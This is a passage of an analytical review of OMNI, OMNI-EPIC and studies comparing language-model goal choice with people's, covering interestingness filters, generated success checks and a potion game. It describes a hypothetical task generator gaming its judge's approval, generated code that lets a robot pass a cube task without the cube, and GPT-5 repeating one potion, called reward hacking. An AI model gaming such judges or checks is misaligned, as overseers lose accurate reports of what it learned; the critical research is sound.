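To test how good the language model's labels were, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with a list of labels written by hand, which they call an oracle. In Crafter, the oracle marks the 15 original achievements as interesting and everything else as boring. In BabyAI, it marks only the four single-instruction tasks as interesting. If the language model's labels were poor, agents trained with the oracle should do clearly better.

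They mostly did not. The researchers compared the two versions at four points in training, on several measures, and all but one of the differences fell short of statistical significance. The agents also practised similar tasks at similar rates. Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that foundation models can capture key aspects of what humans typically find interesting. (With ten runs per version, a moderate difference could have escaped detection, but the results do look close.)

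The problem is that the oracle and the prompts have the same source, so a model could match the oracle in Crafter just by following the rule in the prompt's examples. It would reduce the 105 achievable tasks to the oracle's list of 15. The labelling procedure starts with the task that has the highest success rate, and collecting one piece of wood is never harder than collecting two, so the single version of each achievement enters the interesting set and the model rejects its repeats. In BabyAI, the rule leaves at most one task for each kind of instruction, and the easiest of these are usually the single instructions that the oracle prefers.

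So the comparison shows that the models applied the researchers' distinction about as well as the researchers did. That is useful to an engineer who can explain what counts as boring in a few examples but can't label thousands of tasks. It is much weaker support for the general claim about human interest that Hughes and colleagues base on OMNI, because the only human judgment in the comparison, the oracle, came from the people who designed the test. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) later directly compared models' choices with other people's.

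The experiment would have tested more if the researchers had removed the worked examples, to see whether GPT-4 still rejected the same tasks. They could also have asked people who knew nothing about the project to label the list.

### Compounds, synonyms and a cheaper filter

Zhang and colleagues also tested other kinds of boring task in Crafter. One version used compounds, which join simpler tasks together, such as "collect wood and place table". Another used synonyms, which describe a task in different words. The settings in their published code combine each of these with the numerical repeats.

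They also tried a filter that needs less computation, replacing the language model with sentence embeddings, vectors of the kind that ELLM uses to match an agent's actions with its goals. When the boring tasks were numerical repeats, there was no significant difference between this filter and OMNI. The main Crafter result therefore didn't require a large language model or any sense of what humans find interesting, because measuring the similarity between phrases was enough to detect that "collect 4 wood" resembles "collect wood".

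The embedding filter did worse than OMNI on compound tasks. This is better evidence for the language model, because a compound task can look quite different from each of its parts while requiring nothing new. A single similarity score may miss this redundancy, which a model that understands the phrase can detect.

How much better depends on the prompt, which the paper does not print for this test. If its examples labelled compounds as boring, as the BabyAI examples do with sequences, then GPT-3 was again following a rule it had been shown, though a harder one. If the examples covered only numerical repeats, GPT-3 extended the idea of redundancy to a new kind of task without help, which would be more impressive. The published code includes data from GPT-3's stored answers, so other researchers could at least compare its labels with the intended ones instead of inferring their quality from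 how well the agents learned.

Nobody could dispute the labels in the synonym test, since an agent that practises collecting wood has no reason to practise gathering it as a separate skill. But this also limits what the test can reveal about a model's judgement of what is interesting. Recognising synonyms only takes a good vocabulary, so two people with entirely different interests would give the same answers.

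### Letting GPT-4 write the tasks

The prompt for the AI2-THOR kitchen experiment avoids the problem of worked examples because it contains none. Zhang and colleagues found in testing that GPT-4 didn't need them. The prompt still gives almost the same definition of interest as the BabyAI prompt, but GPT-4 has to apply it without seeing any labelled tasks.

There is also no fixed list of tasks here, so GPT-4 proposes them. The system sends it the tasks that the agent does well (a success rate above 60%) and the tasks that the agent can't do yet. GPT-4 replies with some reasoning and three new tasks that should be learnable and interesting. For each task, it also writes code that describes the kitchen states the agent must bring about, in order. This code serves as the success detector. The new tasks join a growing list, and how often the agent practises each one depends on its learning progress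 on that task.

The paper gives an example from an early stage, when the agent can find the apple, the knife and the potato but can't pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4's answer is that the next tasks should involve simple interactions with familiar objects, along with some new objects to recognise. It lists slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife, and finding the coffee machine. These suggestions are sensible and build on what the agent can do, which ELLM's suggestions could not, because its prompt described only the present moment.

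The code for the first task is looser than its description. It requires the potato to be visible, then the knife to be visible, and then the potato to be sliced, but it doesn't check that the agent is holding the knife. This probably matters little here, since the simulator has a "slice" action, but it shows that GPT-4's goal and its test of that goal can differ even within the same answer.

OMNI's agents learned 13 tasks, against two with learning progress alone and none with uniform sampling. The gap is larger than in Crafter or BabyAI, but the other methods had a serious handicap because their tasks came from a program that strung together up to ten random states of the kitchen, after removing impossible ones such as a fridge in the agent's hand. One example requires the agent to end up holding a broken egg, then slice the bread and leave a potato in the sink. An agent that is still learning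 to find the bread has almost no chance of completing this by accident. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the random tasks were too hard.

The result therefore shows that GPT-4 could suggest tasks at roughly the right level of difficulty, which is valuable in itself, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 also had a sense of what is interesting. One way to test this would be to give another copy of GPT-4 the same prompt without the request for interesting tasks, and compare what the two groups of agents learned. The measure of success would also have to change. Zhang and colleagues counted tasks learned among those already sampled in training, and a model can raise that number by suggesting easy tasks such as "find the fork", "find the spoon" and "find the mug", which would count as three.

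The agent also did not have to specify which object to handle. If the object named in the task was in view and needed the chosen action, the simulator selected it automatically. The kitchen's layout never changed, so the agent could learn where everything was.

The prompt limits GPT-4 only to the available objects and actions. A task can specify whether an object is broken, and the objects include two knives and a stove burner. This freedom does no harm in a simulator. Faldor et al. (2025) gave language models even more freedom in *OMNI-EPIC* by having them write the environments as code, and added a second judgment of whether a task is interesting.

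### Protecting the judge from optimisation

None of OMNI's experiments tests the warning by Zhang and colleagues that optimising against the language model's judgment would spoil it. In Crafter and BabyAI, the task list is fixed and the agent is rewarded for completing tasks, so nothing in the system is trained to get favourable judgments from the language model. In the kitchen experiment, GPT-4 writes new tasks, but it isn't trained to write ones that get better ratings.

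Suppose someone trains a task generator for the household robot with the judge's approval as its reward, and the judge follows the rule from BabyAI and favours new kinds of action. After trying thousands of phrasings, the generator learns that tasks with unfamiliar verbs are almost always approved. It starts proposing tasks such as saluting the kettle and bowing to the toaster. The judge's ratings stay high, but they now reflect how well the generator has learned to get approval rather than how interesting the tasks are.

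Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to train the judge further on human ratings, which they call Open-Endedness with Human Feedback (OEHF). The name echoes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots on people's preferences. In the kettle example, people would look at the generator's recent tasks and mark the salutes as pointless. Developers would then train the judge on these ratings, and the generator would lose its reward for saluting. It would presumably find another weakness in the judge, so the ratings would have to continue for as long as the generator kept learning. OMNI's experiments did not include this step and used GPT-3 and GPT-4 as OpenAI supplied them.

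OEHF would bring back some of the human labour that OMNI was meant to save, although rating a sample of tasks is less work than designing all of them. The choice of raters would also matter, because a judge trained on their ratings would learn their preferences. The people Kant and colleagues recruited for Housekeep often disagreed about where fruit or medicines belong in a tidy house, and there is little reason to expect closer agreement about which chores are interesting. The developers would therefore have to decide how to combine conflicting ratings.

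## OMNI-EPIC: generating tasks as code and judging them twice

In OMNI's kitchen experiment, GPT-4 could write new tasks but not new kitchens. In OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor et al. presented at ICLR in 2025, language models write the whole environment as a Python program: the objects, how they move, the reward and the test for success. (EPIC stands for "Environments Programmed in Code".) The programs run in PyBullet, a physics simulator. The learner is a simulated R2D2 robot that can go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right, jump or do nothing.

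Code can describe far more tasks than an engineer could list, including far more pointless ones. OMNI-EPIC therefore asks the proposer for interesting tasks, then has a second model judge each one again after its code is written.

### Building a bridge from two older ones

The task archive starts with three descriptions: crossing a coloured bridge with gaps, climbing stairs, and kicking a ball into a goal. In the run the paper describes most fully, the first new task was a bridge whose five segments rise and fall. The robot learned to cross both bridges, and the fourth new task combined them into a bridge with six moving segments and one-metre gaps.

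To produce a task like this, the system first picks a task at random from the archive and retrieves the tasks most similar to it. It measures similarity by the cosine between vectors, as ELLM did, but each vector represents a task's description and code. It retrieves five tasks the robot has learned and five it has failed. Faldor et al. chose similar tasks over varied ones so that the proposer could build on what the robot can already do.

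Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, reads these examples and describes the next task. The same model, with a different prompt, then writes the program. For the new bridge, the program puts the two platforms 25 metres apart and moves each segment through a full cycle every two seconds. Let d be the robot's horizontal distance from the end platform before an action, d′ the distance afterwards, and Δt the time the action takes. The reward is

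r = s + (d − d′)/Δt,

where s is 1 if the robot is above the level of the platforms' surface and −1 if it is not. The robot therefore earns reward for staying up and for approaching the far side quickly. If a program fails to run, the model receives the error message and has up to five chances to fix it.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then compares the task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and classifies it as interesting or not. If the task is not interesting, the system discards it and generates another. Otherwise, the robot begins training with a copy of the policy from the most similar task it has already learned. For the new bridge, this was the policy for the earlier moving bridge. Training lasts two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors, and produces a separate policy for each task.

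Finally, a function in the same program checks whether the robot succeeded. The robot succeeded at the bridge task, so the task entered the archive as learned. When the robot fails, a model revises the program and the robot tries again. If it still fails, the task enters the archive as failed.

### What the second judge can see

Faldor et al. give two reasons for a second judge. The first is that the system shows the proposer only a small part of the archive, which it selects before the new task exists. Suppose the proposer's ten examples all involve bridges, and it proposes pushing a box across one. Those examples don't show whether the archive already contains a dozen tasks about pushing boxes. The second judge's examples are the nearest neighbours of the new task, so the box tasks should be among them. Faldor et al. compare this to research, where someone has an idea after reading a few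 papers and then searches the literature to check whether it is new.

The second reason given in OMNI-EPIC is that recognising a good solution is often easier for a model than producing one. The paper cites earlier work for this but doesn't test whether it holds for judging what is interesting.

The judge's prompt is permissive. A task counts as interesting if it meets any of five criteria: it is "novel compared to the old tasks", "creative or surprising", "fun or engaging to watch", "useful according to humans", or not too easy for the robot. Putting the left shoe in the fridge would pass as surprising. A near-copy of a useful chore could pass as useful, although catching near-copies is the main reason for the judge. In the run with the two bridges, the judge rejected one task out of 23.

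The proposer's prompt tells it to ensure that designs "pose no harm to humans and align with human values and ethics", but the second judge's criteria don't mention harm, so nothing checks whether the proposer complied. If a harmful task got past the first model, the second could approve it for being creative.

The two models may also get stuck in a cycle of proposing and rejecting similar tasks, because the system discards rejected tasks without feeding them back to the proposer. Faldor et al. acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely, partly because task generation is random. Most of that randomness must come from the choice of examples, since they ran both models at temperature 0, which makes a model's output most repeatable.

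### Two hundred tasks without training

Faldor et al. ran the system for 200 iterations to see what tasks it would generate over a longer period. They didn't train any robots in this run and assumed that every task would be learned. Starting from three tasks, the system generated others involving moving goals, search and rescue in a two-storey building, dodgeball, and deliveries by conveyor belt. Many of the later tasks had moving platforms or obstacles, which were absent from the starting tasks. Jeff Clune, one of the paper's senior authors, told Science News that his favourite task was clearing the tables in a crowded restaurant.

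OMNI-EPIC's task proposer generated some tasks that its robot, an R2D2 that can only push things, could not do. Clune's favourite task asks the robot to stack dishes neatly and load them into a bin. Another has it sort debris on a construction site, carrying one piece at a time, and a third has it fetch a ball that is too heavy to push all the way. The proposer's prompt states that the robot can't pick up, carry or stack objects, and it forbids tasks that require this. The instruction about harm is in the same prompt, so these tasks are a reason not to rely on it.

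Because success was assumed in this run, the archive listed impossible tasks as mastered skills, and later proposals could build on them. The run is good evidence that the models can produce varied ideas, but weak evidence that they can produce a training curriculum.

Some of the variety is also the kind OMNI was designed to remove. Faldor et al. describe a group of object-retrieval tasks as interesting variations on a theme. The tasks differ in their surroundings (an outdoor field, connected rooms, two levels joined by a ramp), but also in the number of objects and in whether the robot has three minutes or five. OMNI's Crafter prompt had GPT-3 label changes of number as boring. A robot may well benefit from practising in different buildings, but the comparison shows how much a model's judgments of what is interesting depend on what researchers ask it to look for.

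It is also unclear how original the tasks are. Faldor et al. searched online and found no matches, but they can't rule out that the models were reproducing environments from their training data. Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, told Science News that such systems are not truly open-ended, because their language models learned from human data and no longer change.

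### Five runs with training

The first version of the paper, from May 2024, included one run in which robots were trained, and Faldor et al. later added four more. In the original run, the robot learned 16 of the 23 generated tasks and failed six, and the judge rejected the remaining one. Later tasks seemed to change in response to the robot's failures. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks about crossing platforms left out the pushing. After it failed an obstacle course, the next course had fewer obstacles.

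Across five runs of 25 tasks each, agents that reused policies from earlier tasks learned a median of 63.2% of the tasks (confidence interval 42.1% to 69.5%). When Faldor et al. trained a new policy from scratch for each task, the median was 36.8% (31.6% to 53.7%). The intervals overlap, but the gap is large enough that reusing old policies probably helps. Both versions trained for two million steps per task, although the reused policies had also been trained on earlier tasks.

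They also tried three changes to the proposer, and compared the results with the 16 tasks learned in the original run:

- When the proposer received random examples from the archive instead of similar ones, the robot learned five tasks.
- When it received no examples of failed tasks, the robot learned seven, and the proposer kept suggesting tasks like those the robot had already failed.
- When its prompt no longer asked for learnable tasks, the robot learned none.

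The paper shows a single run for each change, so the exact numbers could easily differ in another run. The third change also added a request to the prompt for "rich environments with a large number of diverse objects and terrains", which may have made some of the tasks too hard. Even so, zero out of a whole run suggests that a model asked for interesting tasks won't keep them within the robot's abilities unless it is told to.

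In OMNI-EPIC, the model estimates what the robot could learn next by reading the lists of successes and failures. The paper calls this part of the prompt "learning progress", but OMNI-EPIC does not calculate it as OMNI does. Faldor et al. suggest that future work use measured learning progress to choose among environments.

Each policy handles one task, so these runs don't show that a single agent could acquire all the skills, and the paper doesn't claim they do. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), which shares two authors with OMNI-EPIC, raises the related concern that systems which generate environments as code often discover isolated behaviours and do not sustain progress.

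### Measuring interest with another model

To find out whether the requests for interesting tasks made a difference, Faldor et al. removed them from the proposer's prompt and skipped the second judge. They compared the full system with this version and with another that had no archive. Because the first version removes both the requests and the second judge, the comparison can't show whether a second judge adds anything to a good proposer.

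One measure was diversity. The researchers turned every task into a vector, reduced the vectors to two dimensions, divided the map into a grid and counted the cells each system's tasks occupied. In long runs without training, three per version, the full system's tasks occupied more cells than those of either other version. In the shorter runs with training, the differences were not always statistically significant.

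For the long runs, the paper reports p < 0.05 on a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the results. With three runs of each version, the ranks can be divided between two versions in only 20 ways. Even if every run of the full system beat every run of the other version, an exact test with one result per run would give p = 0.05 if it tested for a difference in one direction, and p = 0.1 if it tested for both. Neither is below 0.05, so the researchers may have used an approximation or several measurements from each run. The pattern held for five grid sizes, which is reassuring, but all five used the same few runs.

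Like other measures of novelty, the cell count can rise because of differences that don't matter to anyone. But it doesn't depend on the judge's opinion, as the second measure does.

That measure, ANNECS-OMNI, extends ANNECS, an earlier count of environments that are neither too easy nor too hard when the system creates them and that an agent eventually solves. ANNECS-OMNI counts only those that a foundation model also judges interesting, given the tasks already solved. Over five runs with training, the full system scored significantly higher than the other two versions, and its score was still rising when the runs ended.

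The extra condition makes this partly circular, because the full system trains only on tasks that a model has judged interesting, and ANNECS-OMNI then uses a model to judge whether they are interesting. The full system's ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI counts were identical, so the model judged every task the robot had learned to be interesting. Faldor et al. interpret this as evidence that all the learned tasks were interesting, but it could equally show that language models give matching answers to similar questions. The full system also did better on plain ANNECS, which is more informative because that count doesn't require tasks to be judged interesting.

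Only one of the evaluations involved human participants, and it tested judgments of success rather than interest. Fifty participants watched videos of the robot, read the task descriptions and decided whether it had completed each task. Their answers matched the success detector's 72.7% of the time. For comparison, if the detector and the participants had each independently passed 16 of 22 attempts, they would have agreed about 60% of the time by chance. The paper doesn't report how often the detector passed a failed attempt or failed a successful one, and these errors have different consequences for training.

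Faldor et al. report no comparable figure for the judge of interestingness. They never asked people whether the tasks it approved were interesting, or whether they would have kept the ones it rejected. They could have done this fairly easily, since they built a game in which people control the robot and play the generated tasks.

### When the code does not match the description

Writing environments as code creates a problem that OMNI's fixed task lists did not have. The judge may approve a sensible description while the program trains the robot to do something else. The paper prints many of its programs in full, so it is possible to compare them with the descriptions. Four of them show how the success checks can go wrong:

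| Task | Success according to the description | Success according to the code |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge with moving segments and gaps | The robot reaches the end platform | The robot is within 25 centimetres of the platform's centre |
| Push a cube into a target zone | The robot pushes the cube into the zone | The robot itself is in the zone |
| Get onto a wall with the help of a box | The robot climbs onto the box, then jumps onto the wall | The robot touches the wall |
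| Start a chain of falling dominoes | The robot starts the chain reaction | At least one domino is moving downwards |

The bridge check is too strict. The platform is three metres across, so reaching it should mean getting within about 1.5 metres of its centre, but the program uses half the platform's thickness instead of half its length. The robot passed anyway, perhaps because its reward encouraged it to keep moving towards the centre. The bridge is also slightly too long, so its last segment overlaps the end platform by a metre.

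The cube task has a more serious error. Its program calculates the distance from the robot to the zone but labels it as the distance from the cube to the zone. The same mistake affects the reward, so a robot can collect the bonus for delivering the cube by driving into the zone without the cube, and it will then pass the success check. Another program from the same run, for almost the same task, measures the distance correctly.

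Faldor et al. argue that the success check is less vulnerable to reward exploitation than the reward is, because the robot doesn't train on it. But one model writes both in the same program, so they aren't independent, and in the cube task they share an error. The check also affects later training, because it determines which tasks the archive lists as learned and which policies the system reuses. If the robot passed the cube task by driving into the zone, the archive would list cube pushing as learned, and the proposer might suggest pushing two cubes.

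Errors can also make the robot look less capable than it is. Faldor et al. attribute some failures to unsuitable rewards or badly constructed environments. When a revision doesn't fix the problem, the archive records a failure, and the proposer may avoid a skill that the robot could have learned with a better program. A false success is harder to correct because the system revises programs only after failures.

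Sometimes a mismatch between the description and the program makes an impossible task possible. In the construction-site program, the robot "picks up" debris by touching it, and the bins are solid blocks, so each piece only has to touch its bin. A robot that pushed all the debris against the right blocks and returned to its starting point would pass. Other mismatches are harmless. One description calls for an upright drawbridge, but the program leaves it horizontal and hangs it more than twelve metres in the air until the robot presses a button.

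No part of the system checks for these mismatches. The repair step handles only errors that stop a program from running, and all of these programs could run. The second judge receives both the code and the description, but is prompted only to judge whether the task is interesting. Faldor et al. tested a model that used images of the robot's attempt to check whether the environment matched the description, but they found it too inaccurate and relied on the generated checks instead.

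### Safety and the limits of the simulator

Faldor et al. write in their introduction that the benefits of general-purpose agents depend on solving their safety problems, including problems specific to open-ended systems. Their only safeguard is one instruction about harm in the proposer's prompt, and they don't test whether it works. The stakes are low while the tasks run only in simulation.

Researchers disagree about what happens as such systems improve. Cong Lu, who worked in Clune's laboratory on a related project, told Science News that open-endedness is "one of the most dangerous areas of machine learning". He compared it to a team of scientists who may not pursue only safe ideas. Foerster thought open-endedness might make AI safer by producing many actors with different interests, which could keep each other in check.

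The simulator also limits which tasks the system can create. Faldor et al. want the system to become "Darwin Complete", or able to generate any possible learning environment. They propose letting it write any code, including code that downloads, installs and modifies other simulators. At present, the generated programs only arrange objects inside PyBullet, and the prompt forbids the model to change which libraries they load. Without these limits, a program could do damage on the computer that runs it even if the robot's task were harmless. The instruction in the proposer's prompt applies only to the design of tasks.

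A physical robot would face the same difficulty with OMNI-EPIC as with ELLM, because the generated success checks read every object's exact position from the simulator. The robot would need to judge success from camera images instead, a method Faldor et al. rejected as too inaccurate. They expect models that interpret images to become good enough for this.

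## An experiment comparing the goals chosen by people and by models

The evaluations of OMNI-EPIC do not settle whether its judge's judgments of what is interesting match people's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), by Gaia Molinaro and three colleagues, tests the related assumption that models choose goals as people do. The researchers had five language models play a game in which players set their own goals, and compared the models' choices with those of 175 people who had played it for an earlier study.

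### The potion game

The player is an apprentice alchemist with six potions to choose from. On each turn, the player picks a potion and then its ingredients, one by one. The flask fills if the ingredients and their order are right, and otherwise stays empty. Each potion has one fixed recipe, which the player has to discover.

Suppose the player picks a yellow potion that needs two ingredients, and the shelf holds mushrooms, a butterfly, a horseshoe and a frog. There are 12 possible ordered pairs, so a random guess works one time in 12. A potion that needs all four has 24 possible orders. The player can see how many ingredients each potion needs, and so knows from the start which ones are harder.

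Some recipes also share hidden structure, so that solving one potion helps with another, while other recipes have no such links. The version printed in the paper lists the green potion twice, once made from four basic ingredients and once from two finished potions.

The game starts with two compulsory attempts at each potion. The player then has six blocks of 24 turns, in which they can choose any potion. After these 144 turns, the player takes a surprise test, with four attempts at each of the six potions and at two new ones whose recipes follow from the others.

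Without the test, it would be hard to tell learning from repetition, because a player who finds one recipe can brew the same potion for the rest of the game. That player would have a perfect record in the free turns but pass only 4 of the 24 test attempts (17%) on the six potions. The human players were university students who earned nothing extra for learning recipes and didn't know about the test, so Molinaro and colleagues attribute most of their effort to intrinsic motivation.

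The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on psychology experiments to imitate people. Each model played 50 games in text form, with all its earlier turns recorded in the prompt.

### What people and models chose

One of the paper's measures, goal entropy, shows how evenly a player spread the 144 free choices. If pᵢ is the share of choices that went to potion i, then

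H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₆ ln p₆).

H is 0 if the player always picks the same potion and ln 6 (about 1.79) if the player picks all six equally often. The table gives the average for each measure. In the last row, 0 means the player's favourite potion was first on the list and 5 means it was last.

| Measure | People | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
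| Success rate in the free turns | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Success rate in the test (six known potions) | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Share of choices that needed two ingredients | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Share of choices that repeated the last potion | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Goal entropy | 1.67 | 0.12 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
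| Position of the favourite potion | 2.11 | 2.42 | 1.66 | 0.00 | 3.62 | 1.16 |

People spread their choices widely, with an entropy of 1.67, which is what a player would get by dividing the turns evenly among about 5.3 potions. They typically worked out the recipes one after another and then cycled through the potions, as if rehearsing them. This lowered their scores in the free turns, since they spent many turns on recipes they hadn't yet found, but they remembered much of what they learned.

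GPT-5, by contrast, succeeded on all 144 free turns in its median game, then scored 17% in the test, which is the score of a player who knows one recipe. It must often have found that recipe during the compulsory practice, which is plausible because two different guesses at each potion give a player about a 60% chance of finding at least one recipe. GPT-5 then brewed that potion repeatedly. Qwen3 32B behaved similarly but failed more often.

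Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, another name for reward exploitation. The label is debatable, because the prompt explained the rules but didn't give the models a purpose that repetition would defeat. The students weren't given a reason to learn all the recipes either, but most of them kept exploring. Perhaps they would have been bored otherwise, in which case the models failed to reproduce the reaction that a filter for interest is supposed to capture.

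Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but less successful. In all 50 games, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list, and in the median game it never filled a flask in the free turns. Since no potion has more than 24 possible recipes, it must have tried the same wrong ones many times. The table shows an extreme bias towards the first option only in Claude, although the paper describes such a bias as common to most of the models. GPT-5 had no such bias, and Qwen3 32B favoured later options.

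In the printed version of the game, four of the six potions need only two ingredients, so a player choosing at random would pick an easy one 67% of the time. People picked easy potions slightly less often than that, while GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B picked them about 90% of the time. Claude's average was close to the human one, although Molinaro and colleagues include it among the models biased towards easy goals. In each game, Claude picked almost only easy potions or almost only hard ones, as we would expect if it took the first potion on the list.

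### Gemini's partial match

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It repeated potions, chose easy ones and cycled through the potions about as often as people did, with no statistically significant difference on any of these measures. It also learned all six recipes in most of its games. Its choices were somewhat less even than people's, and it was less likely to test ingredients in a systematic order, as many of the students did. Because of this exception, the study doesn't show that language models in general can't choose goals in a human-like way.

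Molinaro and colleagues also matched each game played by a model to the person with the most similar overall results. All five models, including Gemini, were further from their nearest person than people were from each other. Some of Gemini's distance probably comes from its near-perfect test scores, which are weak evidence about its choice of goals.

The other general finding was that different runs of the same model varied little. This is clearest in Gemini's test scores, which had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.32 for people. GPT-5, Claude and Qwen3 32B also repeated themselves with unusual consistency. But on other measures, the models varied more than people. GPT-5's success rate in the free turns had a standard deviation of 0.27, compared with 0.22 for people, and every model's goal entropy varied more than people's. Most of these models still lacked the range of approaches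 found among the students.

### Checking the result

The researchers repeated the experiment in several ways to see whether the differences came from the set-up.

Molinaro and colleagues first asked Gemini, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B to reason step by step, in up to 100 words, before each choice. GPT-5 became even more repetitive, picking the same potion 98% of the time. Gemini's entropy rose to 1.70, close to the human figure, but it repeated potions only 30% of the time. The researchers report that Qwen3 32B's choices stayed largely consistent, yet its rate of repetition fell from 94% to 69% and its entropy rose from 0.20 to 0.73. Reasoning therefore seems to help some models. Whether it helps GPT-5 is still partly unclear, because the researchers had set that model to minimal reasoning effort and 100 words leave little room for a plan.

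In another version, the prompt told the same three models to act as a university student taking part in a psychology study for course credit, but this didn't make them choose goals the way people did. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B hardly changed. Gemini overshot, cycling through the potions about ten times per game, compared with twice for people.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the models can predict how people choose. The models were instructed to do their best and respond naturally, and a model could interpret "do your best" as a request to fill as many flasks as possible. They were not asked to predict which potion a student would pick, or whether a student would be tired of the yellow one by that point. Every run also used the same persona, which is a poor way to reproduce the differences between 175 people.

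Changing the story made little difference to most of the models. The researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, and then with "daxes" made from "blickets". GPT-5 stuck to a single goal in both versions. But Claude's success rate in the free turns rose from 7% to 45% with the acrobatics, and Gemini's entropy fell to 1.02, the equivalent of fewer than three goals. Gemini's resemblance to people may therefore depend on the potions. No people played the new versions, so we don't know whether their choices would have changed too.

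Setting the models' temperature to zero did not change most of the results, except that Centaur then repeated the same potion 99% of the time. Shortening the record of earlier turns in the prompt had little effect on which goals the models chose.

Because the students had played on a screen and the models in text, the researchers had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play the original game in a web browser. It repeated its last choice 84% of the time and had an entropy of 0.30. Unlike GPT-5, it often repeated recipes that didn't work, and it succeeded on only 27% of its free turns. The researchers acknowledge that some of this may reflect trouble reading the screen.

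The last check used a different game, from a study of why people stick with goals for too long. The player fills nets with crab, octopus or fish, and switching to another animal empties the net. People tend to keep filling a net after switching has become the better option. Gemini and Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people, GPT-5 persisted more, and Centaur gave up on nets too early. Claude switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each. Gemini matched people on all three of the researchers' measures, but the human data were public and may have been in its training data. The prompt told the models to score as many points as possible, so the game tests how they choose ways to reach a given goal more than which goals they choose freely.

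### From choosing a goal to judging one

Based on their findings, Molinaro and colleagues warn against using models as proxies for human judgments of what is interesting, and they cite OMNI and OMNI-EPIC as examples of this practice. The warning is reasonable, but results from the potion game are weak evidence about these filters.

The models chose goals for themselves, but a filter has to judge which goals people would find interesting, which is a different skill. GPT-5 might brew one potion 144 times and still recognise, if asked, that most people would have tried something else by then.

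The potions also give a model very little to judge. Human writing may help a model see that loading the dishwasher is more worthwhile than putting a shoe in the fridge, but it gives no reason to prefer the yellow potion to the green one. The potions differ in how hard they are and how much the player has already learned about each. Molinaro and others, who collected the human data in an earlier study, attribute people's choices to "latent learning progress" in its title. OMNI measures learning progress with a formula, so the potion game mostly tests something that OMNI's language model doesn't do. The game is more relevant to OMNI-EPIC, where the model also estimates what the robot could learn next.

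Existing filters also guard against the most striking failure. ELLM has a rule against repeated rewards, and OMNI's prompt includes a request for tasks unlike those already mastered. The potion prompt contained neither. It would be useful to add OMNI's instruction to "learn as many different skills as possible" to that prompt and see whether GPT-5 still stays with one potion.

Claude's tendency to pick the first option is more worrying for a filter, because OMNI also gives its model a list. If the order of the list affects which tasks the model marks as boring, the filter is partly selecting tasks by position. Engineers can easily test for this by shuffling the list and running the model again.

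Another experiment distinguishes between a model choosing goals as people do and choosing goals that people like. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 176 people a list of ordinary objects and asked them to imagine passing the time in a room with those objects and to invent at least three tasks using them. They gave GPT-4o the same request, and in one version added a description of an individual participant's values and thinking style.

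GPT-4o's tasks were noticeably different from people's. When the model was given the descriptions, 74% of its tasks were mental or artistic activities such as music and writing. Relaxation and household activities made up 32% of people's tasks but only 5% of the model's. When the room contained another person, 58% of people's tasks involved more than one player, but GPT-4o suggested far fewer of these. The descriptions didn't make the model's tasks much more like people's. For example, people who valued openness to change tended to invent more novel tasks, but GPT-4o didn't show this pattern when given their descriptions.

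Yet 75 other people, who rated the tasks without knowing who had written them, found GPT-4o's more fun and more novel. The comparison slightly favoured the model, since the raters saw all the valid human tasks but only the first one from each of GPT-4o's runs. They also judged the tasks from written descriptions, without trying them. Even so, a model can choose quite differently from people and still suggest tasks they like.

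A filter's purpose determines which of these it needs. Someone designing party games could ignore the gap, but the owners of a household robot might be unhappy with a filter that approved a xylophone recital and gave folding towels a low rating. Neither experiment asked a model to judge a list of goals on other people's behalf, which is closer to what OMNI does and what later work has tried with mathematics problems.

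### Agents left to choose their own activities

The potion game offers six goals. Several researchers have instead let models choose freely what to do, which allows a much larger range of goals but gives up the controlled comparison with people.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, telling them in the prompt that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model could store notes and send messages to an operator. A program restarted the model for ten cycles, feeding it its own last response. In seven of the 18 runs, the model set itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 invented a variation on an algorithm inspired by ant colonies, wrote a simulation to test it, and looked for bugs by reasoning through the code, which it could not run. In four runs the model experimented on its own thinking, and in the other seven it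 wrote about its own nature.

GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in every run, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote about its own nature in every run. The other three models varied between runs. This supports the finding that runs of the same model tend to be alike, but only in the broad type of activity, since GPT-5 worked on different projects in different runs. Szeider also used low temperatures, which reduce variety. The models had only notes and messages to work with, so it isn't surprising that many of them wrote about themselves.

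In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent on the small model Qwen3-4B and let it read and write files, run code and keep a memory file between runs. When no user gave it a task, it had to propose one and then solve it. It solved its tasks well but chose unimaginative ones: a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter and several programs to check for square numbers. The researchers point out that these exercises are common in such models' training data.

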